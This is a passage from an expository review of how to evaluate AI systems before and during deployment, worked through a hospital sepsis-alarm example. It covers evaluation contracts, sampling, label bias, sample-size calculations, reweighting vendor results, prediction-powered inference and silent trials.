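Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, address a different problem. Organisations collect logs and incident reports to monitor their systems, and people later use the same data to compare systems, as has happened with crash and disengagement reports from self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. The following elements have to fit together:

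- **Intended capability:** what the system is supposed to be able to do.
- **Measured outcome:** the events that the evaluator will count as evidence of that capability.
- **Exposure:** the number of opportunities for those events to occur. Ten missed cases mean something different among 50 patients with sepsis than among 5,000.
- **Domain:** the users, places and conditions that the claim covers.
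- **Data-generating process:** who records the events, how they define them, and what goes unrecorded.
- **Comparator:** the alternative against which the evaluator judges the system.

The evaluator should work out what evidence is needed from the claim or decision, rather than from the data available. The evaluator should do this before deployment, because nobody can later recover information that the system never logged.

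The contract should also cover access to the data and the evaluator's independence. The organisation that operates a system often has both the best data about it and a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators, since many evaluations would be impossible without them. They ask operators to be open about their definitions and methods, and recommend independent replication where possible.

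Neither paper tests whether its method leads to better decisions. The rail operator is invented, and Lin and colleagues call their contract conceptual and give no completed example. *CIRCLE* adds little independent support for context specification, because the three people who wrote the rail example also worked on it. Researchers might test the methods by having some purchasing teams write a brief and a contract while others worked as usual, then comparing how well the systems they bought performed. For now, the case for both methods rests on the mistakes they seem likely to prevent. Both methods also take considerable effort. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the necessary skills, and Schwartz and colleagues think that sustained evaluation of this kind may be beyond many teams working alone.

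### Drawing the boundary of the setting

The car industry's standard way to describe a bounded setting is the operational design domain, the set of conditions an automated driving system is designed to work in. The standards body ASAM gives the example of a motorway system whose domain might include only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. A slow shuttle's domain might instead be predefined urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists.

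According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer must demonstrate that a vehicle drives safely within its defined operating conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver. If the developer can't demonstrate enough safety, it may have to narrow those conditions. For a sepsis alarm, a safe state could be displaying "no estimate" when a patient's measurements are missing, since a reassuringly low risk score would be dangerous.

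A description of the domain should also specify whether it includes conditions it doesn't list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, describes two options in an ASAM standard: a restrictive definition, which excludes unlisted conditions, and a permissive one, which includes them. If the hospital's document doesn't mention the maternity ward, a restrictive definition means the alarm can't be used there until someone has tested it on that ward.

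Defining the setting has limits when a system learns from data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often use machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the conditions. The boundaries people can describe may also differ from the ones that affect how the model performs. "Adults on general wards" is clear to a nurse, but it includes patients just out of intensive care, whose measurements may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Testers also can't try everything inside the boundary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls only for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios, since nobody can list every possible driving situation.

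### Choosing a comparator and a threshold

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The 99.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that the app can detect melanoma.

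Whether to compare the app with the average doctor or the best one depends partly on the app's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly checks of high-risk patients, but that a lower standard may be enough if it supports family doctors. If the app does something nobody did before, there may be no existing procedure to compare it with, and the evaluator has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

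Even heavily regulated industries leave much of this decision to developers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if it is riskier overall than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within its domain. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible figure, but allows other measures. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for such vehicles in June. The draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain but contained no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

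### A contract for the sepsis alarm

The hospital in the following example has no sepsis alarm, but its staff eventually recognise every case themselves. An alarm would therefore help only when it alerted them sooner. The hospital expects 300 cases of sepsis per 10,000 patient stays. All the figures in the example are assumptions.

A panel of doctors, nurses and former patients decides that it would accept up to 20 unneeded alerts to get one patient treated earlier, so a miss counts as much as 20 unneeded alerts. Each unneeded alert takes about 15 minutes of staff time. Running the alarm takes another 150 hours of staff time per 10,000 stays, as much as about 600 unneeded alerts.

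Let E be the number of patients the alarm catches early and U the number of unneeded alerts, both per 10,000 stays. Measured in unneeded alerts, the cost without the alarm is 20 × 300. The cost with it is 20 × (300 − E) + U + 600. The alarm is worth having only if the second figure is lower, which means that

20E − U > 600

| Element | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Intended capability | Warning staff of sepsis early enough for them to start treatment sooner |
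| Measured outcome | E counts patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags in the 12 hours before staff first suspect it; U counts all other alerts |
| Exposure | Every stay during the test, including nights and weekends |
| Domain | Patients aged 18 and over on this hospital's general wards, with vital signs entered at least every six hours; the alarm must show "no estimate" if entries stop |
| Data-generating process | The alarm receives each record as it stood at the time; two doctors who cannot see the alerts read the notes and decide who had sepsis and when staff first suspected it |
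| Comparator | The same wards without an alarm |
| Access and independence | The hospital's analysts do the counting; the vendor may check their work but not change the definitions |
| Acceptance threshold | 20E − U is above 600, and so is its whole 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the sample; for patients on dialysis, 20E − U is above zero |

Suppose the alarm flags 240 of the 300 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%. Staff already suspected sepsis in 150 of them, so the alarm caught only 90 early. It also sent 1,350 alerts for patients without sepsis. Together with the 150 for patients staff already suspected, that makes 1,500 unneeded alerts. The result is 20 × 90 − 1,500 = 300, which means the early warnings are worth more than the interruptions, but not by enough to cover the running costs, so the hospital should reject the alarm.

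If the panel had valued an early catch at 30 unneeded alerts, the result would have been 1,200, which is above 600. The panel therefore has to choose the ratio before seeing any results. Otherwise, a manager who favored the alarm could pick a ratio that let it pass.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using a single ratio assumes one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But any setting of the alarm accepts some misses to avoid some false alarms, so the trade-off exists even if the ratio is unstated. The hospital can at least publish E and U separately, so people who would choose a different ratio can redo the calculation.

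### Ways to get the contract wrong

Reading notes to find out when staff first suspected sepsis is slow. The analysts could save time by having a computer count every patient with sepsis whom the alarm flagged at any point during their stay. But this would raise E from 90 to 240, lower U to 1,350, and raise the result from 300 to 3,450. The alarm would pass easily without helping any more patients. Lin and colleagues call this kind of error a construct mismatch, because the thing measured is not the capability in the claim.

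A contract can name one comparator and still omit an important one. A better alarm might catch 120 patients early with 1,500 unneeded alerts, score 900, and pass when compared with wards that have no alarm. But the hospital might be able to program a simple rule that alerts staff when a patient's pulse and temperature are both high. If that rule caught 100 patients early with 1,000 unneeded alerts, it would score 1,000 and cost almost nothing to run, so the hospital would be paying for the worse option.

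A setting that is too broad can hide a failure. Suppose the contract also covered the emergency department, and the alarm caught 60 patients early there with 150 unneeded alerts. On the general wards, it caught another 60 with 1,350 unneeded alerts. The combined result would be 900, a pass, even though the result for the wards alone would be −150. A hospital that noticed this could reasonably propose using the alarm only in the emergency department and test that narrower claim on new patients.

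The contract can also describe a workflow that nobody follows. Holmes and colleagues cite reviews that found AI documentation to be often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. The hospital's policy might require nurses to enter vital signs as they take them, while nurses on busy nights write them on paper and type them in at the end of the shift. If the analysts replay the records by the time of measurement, the alarm appears to warn of sepsis at 3 a.m., when in real use it would have had no data until 7 a.m. The analysts can fix this by using the time of entry, but only if they know about the paper notes, and the simplest way to find out is to ask a nurse who works nights.

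## Drawing representative cases and estimating performance

After writing its contract, the hospital needs patients to test the alarm on and a correct answer about whether each one had sepsis. It must decide which list to draw the patients from, how to draw them, what period to cover and who determines the correct answers. Any of these choices can change the result by ten percentage points or more.

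### Choosing the cases

The sampling frame is the list from which testers draw their cases. For the sepsis alarm, it should contain every adult stay on the general wards. A list limited to patients who had a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, would offer more complete records. But doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so this list would leave out many of the patients the alarm is meant to catch early. Adding more patients from the same list wouldn't fix this. In its advice to US defence evaluators, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that a larger test set reduces random variation in the result but does not remove the bias of a set that covers too narrow a range of conditions.

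Testers can draw cases from the frame at random or take consecutive cases, meaning everyone who arrives during a period. Either method stops them from picking the clearest examples. Public image collections are often assembled differently. *Early Lung Cancer Detection via AI-Enhanced CT Image Processing Software*, which relied on such collections, warns that they may contain extra cancer cases and leave out scans of poor technical quality, which hospitals still have to read. The mix of patients also matters. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by their likelihood of having a finding, as estimated before considering the X-ray. For several findings, including fluid around the lungs, the models' performance differed between the groups.

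The time window should be long enough to include nights, weekends and the winter flu season, but recent enough to resemble the coming year. A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate did well on more than 8,000 London patients, but Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say it needs retesting because vaccines have since arrived. The window should also end before staff start using the alarm, since treatment prompted by an alert can change the outcome used as the label. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear, so a bank that tests a credit model on last month's loans will find almost no defaults, even if the model is bad.

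The contract requires a separate result for patients on dialysis. Suppose 500 of 10,000 stays involve these patients. A random sample of 1,000 stays would include only about 50 dialysis stays. The analysts could instead take all 500 and a random 500 of the other 9,500. To estimate performance for the wards as a whole, they would weight each stay by one divided by its chance of selection, so each dialysis stay would count once and each other stay 19 times. If the alarm is wrong for 20% of dialysis stays and 6% of the others, the unweighted average in this sample is 13%, while the weighted average is 6.7%, the true figure for the wards.

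This becomes harder when several characteristics matter at once. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a sample balanced on each characteristic separately can still misrepresent combinations of them. A test set could contain the right proportions of women and of Black patients but hardly any Black women, and a failure in that group would go unnoticed. Testers can't balance every combination, so they have to decide which groups matter most.

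### Finding the correct answers

The right source of reference labels depends on the claim being tested. A hospital testing software that looks for lung nodules on X-rays could take the correct answers from radiologists who read the same X-rays, or from CT scans. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* notes that the task looks harder when the answers come from CT, because CT reveals nodules that are barely visible on an X-ray. If the hospital uses the radiologists' answers, it can check whether the software matches a radiologist but not how many nodules both miss.

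Doctors often order the definitive test for only some patients, and are more likely to order it after a positive result, which causes verification bias. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 180 of the ill patients and 980 of the healthy ones. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone it flagged, but to only a tenth of the 8,840 others.

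| | All patients | Patients who got the definitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Ill and not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 980 | 980 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 8,820 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

An analyst who used only the tested patients would wrongly conclude both that the system almost never misses a sick person and that it raises a false alarm for half of healthy people. This problem, called verification bias, was common in older medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

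Giving the remaining patients a different test can cause a related problem, called differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied instead on the absence of later evidence of an embolism. A scan that missed a small clot would therefore count as a correct negative if the clot dissolved by itself.

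If the hospital can't give everyone the definitive test, it can test all the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* did this with children screened for rheumatic heart disease. In the example above, the analyst could count each tested, unflagged patient ten times, which would bring both figures back to 90%. This works because the unflagged patients were chosen for testing at random. If doctors chose them, the analyst would need a correction such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025). These corrections assume that the recorded data capture every reason for the doctors' choices that is related to the disease. That assumption would fail if, for example, a doctor ordered the test because a patient "looked grey" and nobody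 recorded it.

Even a random sample can give an unstable estimate of sensitivity if the system misses few patients. A 10% sample has about one chance in eight of containing none of the 20 missed patients, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. If it contained four, the estimate would be 82%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in a simulated dataset, where the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 as they varied the number of missed cases from zero to four.

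### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the correct answer, even in pathology, which is supposed to be the gold standard for skin cancer. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in which agreement between pathologists had a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

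Testers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which makes a 3–2 decision look as certain as a unanimous one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five agreed, but only 63% when they split 3–2, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A test made up mostly of disputed cases therefore can't distinguish an expert from a poor guesser.

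Ignoring disagreement in the labels can also hide a model's weaknesses. When the labels were nearly or fully unanimous, the radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points at spotting medical devices such as tubes. When the labels split 3–2, the models were about four points ahead. Both gaps are in F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. They also recommend treating a third doctor who settles a disagreement as one more opinion, since a different third doctor might have decided the other way.

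Lionetti and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement in the score, so that an image six out of ten experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive. In their experiments with medical images, this often changed which model ranked first. They did not test whether the new top model would be better for patients. But a hospital can easily keep each doctor's vote and check whether its choice between two products depends on how it counts the votes. It shouldn't drop the disputed cases, because cases like them will come up when the system is in use.

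Labelling mistakes distort test results most when a condition is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the doctors who label the records recognise all 200 but also label 1% of the healthy patients as ill. That adds 98 false cases. A perfect alarm would flag only the 200 ill patients, so its measured sensitivity would be 200 out of 298, or 67%.

### Keeping the cases independent of development

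The developer should not have used any of the test cases to build the model. If there are several images per patient, the developer should not have used any image from a patient in the test set, since two X-rays of the same chest can be nearly identical. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators not to reuse a test set once the developer has seen it, even if the developer needed it only to run the test. A developer who sees which patients an alarm missed can adjust the alarm to catch them, and its next score on those patients will overstate how well it works on new patients.

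The buyer can make a similar mistake. Suppose a hospital tests five alarms on 100 patients with sepsis and buys the one with the highest sensitivity. If all five have a true sensitivity of 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, the winner's measured sensitivity will average nearly 85% by luck. The estimate is also too high when a hospital tries many alert thresholds and reports the result for the best one. The hospital can choose a product or threshold on one set of cases, but it needs a second set to measure how well its choice works.

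### What an alert means at different prevalences

A cheap way to test a system is to collect equal numbers of people with and without the condition. If the system has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, 90% of its alerts in this test will be correct. On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the formula for positive predictive value gives

(0.90 × 0.20) ÷ (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 69%

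At a prevalence of 2%, it gives

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 = 16%

Among 1,000 patients at the lower prevalence, the system would correctly flag 18 and falsely flag 98. Nurses would soon notice that about five out of six alerts were false, even though the system was working as well as it did in the test.

The balanced test is still useful for estimating sensitivity and specificity, as long as both groups resemble the patients on the ward. To estimate how likely an alert is to be correct, the hospital also needs the prevalence among its own patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises involving radiologists and other clinicians in estimating prevalence. The result is approximate because sensitivity and specificity may also differ between settings.

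### How many cases a test needs

To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.90 with a margin of 0.05 takes 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 cases after rounding up. All 139 people must have the condition, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have it. At a prevalence of 2%, the tester would need about 6,950 consecutive or randomly drawn patients to find them. If the hospital wants equal precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, and the condition is just as common in that group, it needs about 69,500. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on every record, labelling all 69,500 would take more than 23,000 hours.

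A hospital that can't test that many patients could accept a margin of 0.10, which reduces the requirement for the smaller group to 35 people with the condition, or about 17,500 patients overall. It could also oversample the group, or pool cases with similar hospitals, though pooling could hide differences between them. If it tests 1,000 patients and finds only two people from the group with the condition, both correctly flagged, it shouldn't report a sensitivity of 100% for that group.

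The formula assumes independent cases, but several images from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. If each patient contributes m images and the errors on a patient's images have a correlation of ρ, testers can divide the total number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to estimate the equivalent number of independent cases. With four images from each of 250 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 400 independent cases.

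Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. The sepsis contract requires the alarm to display "no estimate" when nurses stop entering vital signs. Suppose the hospital tries this 300 times and the alarm does it every time. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

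If a hospital tests an alarm 300 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If all 300 took place during one network outage, the hospital would learn little more than how the alarm behaved in that outage.

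Models that give probabilities need larger tests, because the tester also checks whether the probabilities are right. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome), and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the studies' estimates of the actual risk ranged from about zero to 30%.

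Riley and colleagues recommend choosing how precisely to estimate each performance measure, calculating the sample size each one needs, and using the largest. For the COVID-19 model, they expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and an AUC of 0.77. Estimating the AUC precisely enough would take 347 patients, and comparing the total number of predicted and actual events would take 423. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, required the largest sample, 949 patients. That sample would include 408 patients with the outcome, so the rule of 200 events would have provided less than half the events needed. To use this method, a tester has to guess how the model will perform and how its predictions will be distributed. The original development study is a reasonable source for these guesses, and a small pilot can improve them.

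### Adjusting a vendor's results to the local mix

If the vendor has already run a large test, the hospital may be able to reuse the results. Suppose the vendor found a sensitivity of 0.95 in younger patients and 0.75 in older ones, and 80% of the ill patients in its test were younger. The overall sensitivity was

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91

At the hospital, only 30% of the ill patients are younger, so the expected sensitivity is

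0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.81

The hospital should expect the alarm to miss 19% of cases instead of 9%, and it can calculate this without testing any patients.

Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, so each group's weight must be its share of those patients. If older people make up 70% of all patients and are twice as likely to be ill as younger people, they account for 82% of the ill patients, and the expected sensitivity falls to 0.79.

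The calculation also assumes that sensitivity within each age group is the same in both places, which may be false. The hospital's older patients might more often take drugs that slow the pulse, which could hide the fast pulse that can signal sepsis. If sensitivity among these older patients were 0.65, the overall figure would be 0.74. The hospital could group patients by drug as well as age, but only if the vendor reported results for those groups. To check the assumption, the hospital would need local patients with known outcomes.

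Reweighting also widens the margin of error. If the vendor's test included 200 ill patients, 160 younger and 40 older, the 95% margin on its original figure would be about four percentage points either way. The margin on the hospital's figure would be about nine points, because that figure depends mostly on the 40 older patients.

The hospital can adjust a positive predictive value by putting its own prevalence into the formula. This assumes that only the prevalence changes, a condition called label shift, which *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) covers. Under that assumption, the hospital can also estimate its prevalence without labels. An alarm with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 11.6% of patients when 2% are ill, so if it flags 11.6% of the hospital's patients, the estimated prevalence is 2%. But a small error in the specificity can change this estimate substantially.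 If the local specificity were actually 0.89, the same 11.6% would imply a prevalence of 0.8%.

### Importance weighting

With two age groups, the hospital can do the reweighting by hand. With dozens of characteristics, it needs a more general method called importance weighting. Let p(x) be how common an input x is in the vendor's test data and q(x) how common it is at the hospital. Each vendor case gets the weight w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x), and the expected error at the hospital is

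R_Q(f) = E[w(x) L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the vendor's data

The hospital needs its own inputs, but not their correct answers, to estimate the weights. The method assumes covariate shift, where only the inputs change. It also requires that every kind of patient at the hospital appear in the vendor's data, because weighting cannot make up for a missing group.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. If the vendor tested 1,000 patients, 800 younger and 200 older, and the hospital's mix is 30% younger and 70% older, each older patient gets a weight of 3.5 and each younger one 0.375. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives 390, so the 1,000 vendor cases provide about as much information as 390 local ones. When the weights account for many characteristics, a few unusual patients can dominate the result. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate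 Shift* (2026) describes weighting as generally necessary for an unbiased estimate but warns about weights that vary widely. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) studied a related problem, training a model to predict students' results in another population, and found that under moderate shift the added variance outweighed the reduction in bias.

A more serious failure occurs when the recorded data change but the people do not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, subscribers used the service less. In another, their behaviour stayed the same, but a fault in joining two database tables set the recorded activity of half of them to zero. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score without using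 the new outcomes.

| What changed | Error if one assumes no change in F1 | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked very well when behaviour changed. After the database fault, it was worse than assuming that nothing had happened, because it treated active subscribers whose activity was wrongly recorded as zero as if they had stopped listening. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same, did better after the fault and worse when behaviour changed. Someone who saw only that recorded activity had fallen could not have known which method to use. Leest and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, using information about faults in the data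 pipeline. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it requires someone to have monitored the relevant part of the pipeline.

A hospital could easily have the same problem. If a new laboratory system stops sending results to the alarm, patients' records may resemble those of people who didn't need a blood test, and those people tend to be healthier.

### Using the model's own confidence

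Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers. In the simplest one, a tester runs the model on unlabelled local cases and averages the probabilities it gives to its chosen answers. If they average 92%, the tester estimates an accuracy of 92%. The estimate is reliable only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and neural networks are often overconfident.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes several corrections that all use labelled cases from the original setting. Difference of confidences measures how far average confidence exceeded accuracy in that setting and subtracts the gap from average confidence on local cases. Average thresholded confidence finds a confidence threshold such that the share of original cases above it equals the original accuracy, then uses the share of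 local cases above it as the estimate. Both assume that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same in the new setting.

Li and colleagues tested four such methods on 197 shifts. Most were artificial distortions of small photographs of everyday objects, and the others included skin images from seven outside collections. On average, the estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points for accuracy, 20 for sensitivity and 31 for positive predictive value. Correcting each class separately reduced these errors to 5.8, 15 and 27 points. A hospital that cares mainly about missed cases would learn little from a sensitivity estimate with a typical error of 15 points.

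The assumption behind these methods can fail between hospitals. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. They also adjusted the models' confidence to fit the Stanford data. At the new location, the adjustment left the overall calibration error almost unchanged but made both models more confident in their wrong answers for both conditions tested. The adjustment used only 202 Stanford images, so a larger set might have worked better. Outside medicine, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods based on average confidence tended to overestimate how well radar detectors worked after the environment changed.

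No method of estimating performance without local labels is reliable under every shift, for much the same reason that the learner in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* needed labelled cases from the target. Suppose two hospitals have identical X-rays, but a shadow that usually means pneumonia at one usually means an old scar at the other. Both hospitals will get the same estimate, and it will be wrong for at least one of them.

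### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference requires some local labels but tries to make them go further. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its alarm is wrong over 10,000 stays, and doctors have time to check only 200. A cheaper judge, such as a language model that reads the discharge notes, can assess all of them, although it makes mistakes of its own. The estimate is

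θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F̄_all − F̄_checked)

Here Ȳ is the error rate the doctors found in the 200 stays, F̄_checked is the rate the cheap judge found in those stays, and F̄_all is the rate it found in the rest. λ sets how much weight the judge gets. If the doctors found errors in 8% of the checked stays, and the judge reported 5% for those and 6% for the others, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 8 + 6 − 5 = 9%. The judge reported too few errors in both groups, but the subtraction cancels this bias. The remaining 1-point difference is evidence that the 200 stays were slightly easier than the rest.

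The cancellation requires the doctors to check a random sample of the stays to which the result will apply. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes in applying the method to AI evaluation. But a good judge reduces the number of labels needed. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction saved is roughly R², the proportion of the variation in the true answers that the judge's predictions explain, so a judge that explains half the variation roughly halves the number of stays the doctors must check.

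A bad judge can make the estimate worse. A popular version of the method, PPI++, uses the labelled cases to choose λ, and its inventors promised that it would always improve on the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only when there are many labels. With n labels and normally distributed data, the judge helps only if its predictions have a correlation of more than 1 ÷ √(n − 2) with the true answers, which is about 0.24 for 20 labels. PPI++ can also give overconfident results. In one experiment with 20 labels and a good predictor, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Using half the labels to choose λ and the other half to produce the estimate avoids the overconfidence but requires a somewhat better judge.

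The judge must also be independent of the labels. If the hospital trained it on the same 200 stays, it would look more accurate on them than it is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the intervals too narrow, and *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation with 200 labels. Coverage was 87% instead of the intended 95%, and two corrections brought it back to about 94%.

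When a condition is rare, the hospital still has too few ill patients to check. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 200 stays will include about four ill patients, and the doctors can look for the judge's mistakes about ill patients only in those four stays. They would do better to check a larger share of the stays that the alarm or the judge flags, along with a random sample of the others, and to weight each stay by one divided by its chance of selection.

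## Testing on local cases before anyone acts on the output

Estimates made without local labels are too unreliable to base a purchase on, so the hospital eventually has to test the alarm on its own patients. Two kinds of test do this without putting anyone at risk. In a retrospective run, analysts feed old records through the alarm and compare its output with what happened to the patients. In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the alarm runs on current patients, but doctors and nurses never see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective, in the intended clinical setting, and without effect on patient care.

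### Replaying old records

A retrospective run is fast because the outcomes are already known, and it is good for catching crude mismatches. For example, if the hospital's laboratory stores lactate, a blood measurement used to detect sepsis, under a different name from the one the alarm uses, the alarm will treat it as missing for every patient. Analysts can spot this by counting how often each input is blank. Old records also make it easier to test the alarm on small groups, since five years of stays will include far more dialysis patients with sepsis than a few months will.

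The main weakness of testing on old records is that they are more complete and accurate than live ones. By the time a patient goes home, staff have corrected wrong entries, late results have arrived and someone has added the final diagnosis. As with the vital signs that nurses type in at the end of a shift, analysts have to go by when each entry reached the record, which they can do only if the hospital kept that time.

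Testers also have to decide which of the alarm's many scores to count. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm sold by the American health records company Epic, updates its score several times an hour. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a 2024 study in which researchers varied the cut-off time for counting scores. With scores from the whole stay, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than a coin toss, with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Once a doctor has ordered the culture, the record strongly suggests that the doctor suspects an infection, and a model can do well on the test by using that information.

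### Running the alarm silently

For a silent trial, the hospital connects the finished model to its live data, stores every score with the time and the inputs behind it, and waits for the outcomes. The model must stay the same throughout, or the results will combine the performance of different versions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a trial at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, of a model that predicts how long a child will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and the researchers checked its performance month by month.

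*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* gives a useful list of things to check during a silent phase. Besides accuracy and calibration, it includes whether the data are available, how often inputs are missing, how long the model takes, and how often the model is used on patients it wasn't meant for. Local testing and training data disclosure differ most on problems like these.

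| Problem | Retrospective run | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Finds those absent from the archive, but not those that reach the archive and never reach the alarm | Finds both |
| Different coding or units | Finds them if the run uses the same conversion software as the live system | Finds them |
| Late data | Finds them only if the archive kept arrival times | Finds them |
| Changed mix of patients | Covers changes up to the last record | Covers the months of the trial |
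| Small groups and rare failures | Can draw on years of cases | Usually has few cases |
| Staff ignoring or over-trusting the alarm | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |

A hospital that does both can also work out why the results differ. Suppose the alarm flagged 80% of sepsis cases in last year's records but only 68% in the silent trial. The analysts then run the same alarm on the archived records of the trial patients, and it flags 78%. The 68% and 78% figures come from the same patients with the same outcomes, so the ten-point gap must be due to data that arrived in the archive but did not reach the alarm in time. The software team would need to fix that problem. The remaining two points could reflect a change in the patients or chance.

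During a silent trial, the alarm may correctly flag a patient whom the staff have missed. The hospital has to decide in advance whether anyone will look at the scores in real time, and what they will do then. If they step in, the patient is better off, but the analysts must mark the case because they no longer know what would have happened without the intervention. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial in which the team took the simpler course of reviewing the software's output only afterwards. They used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

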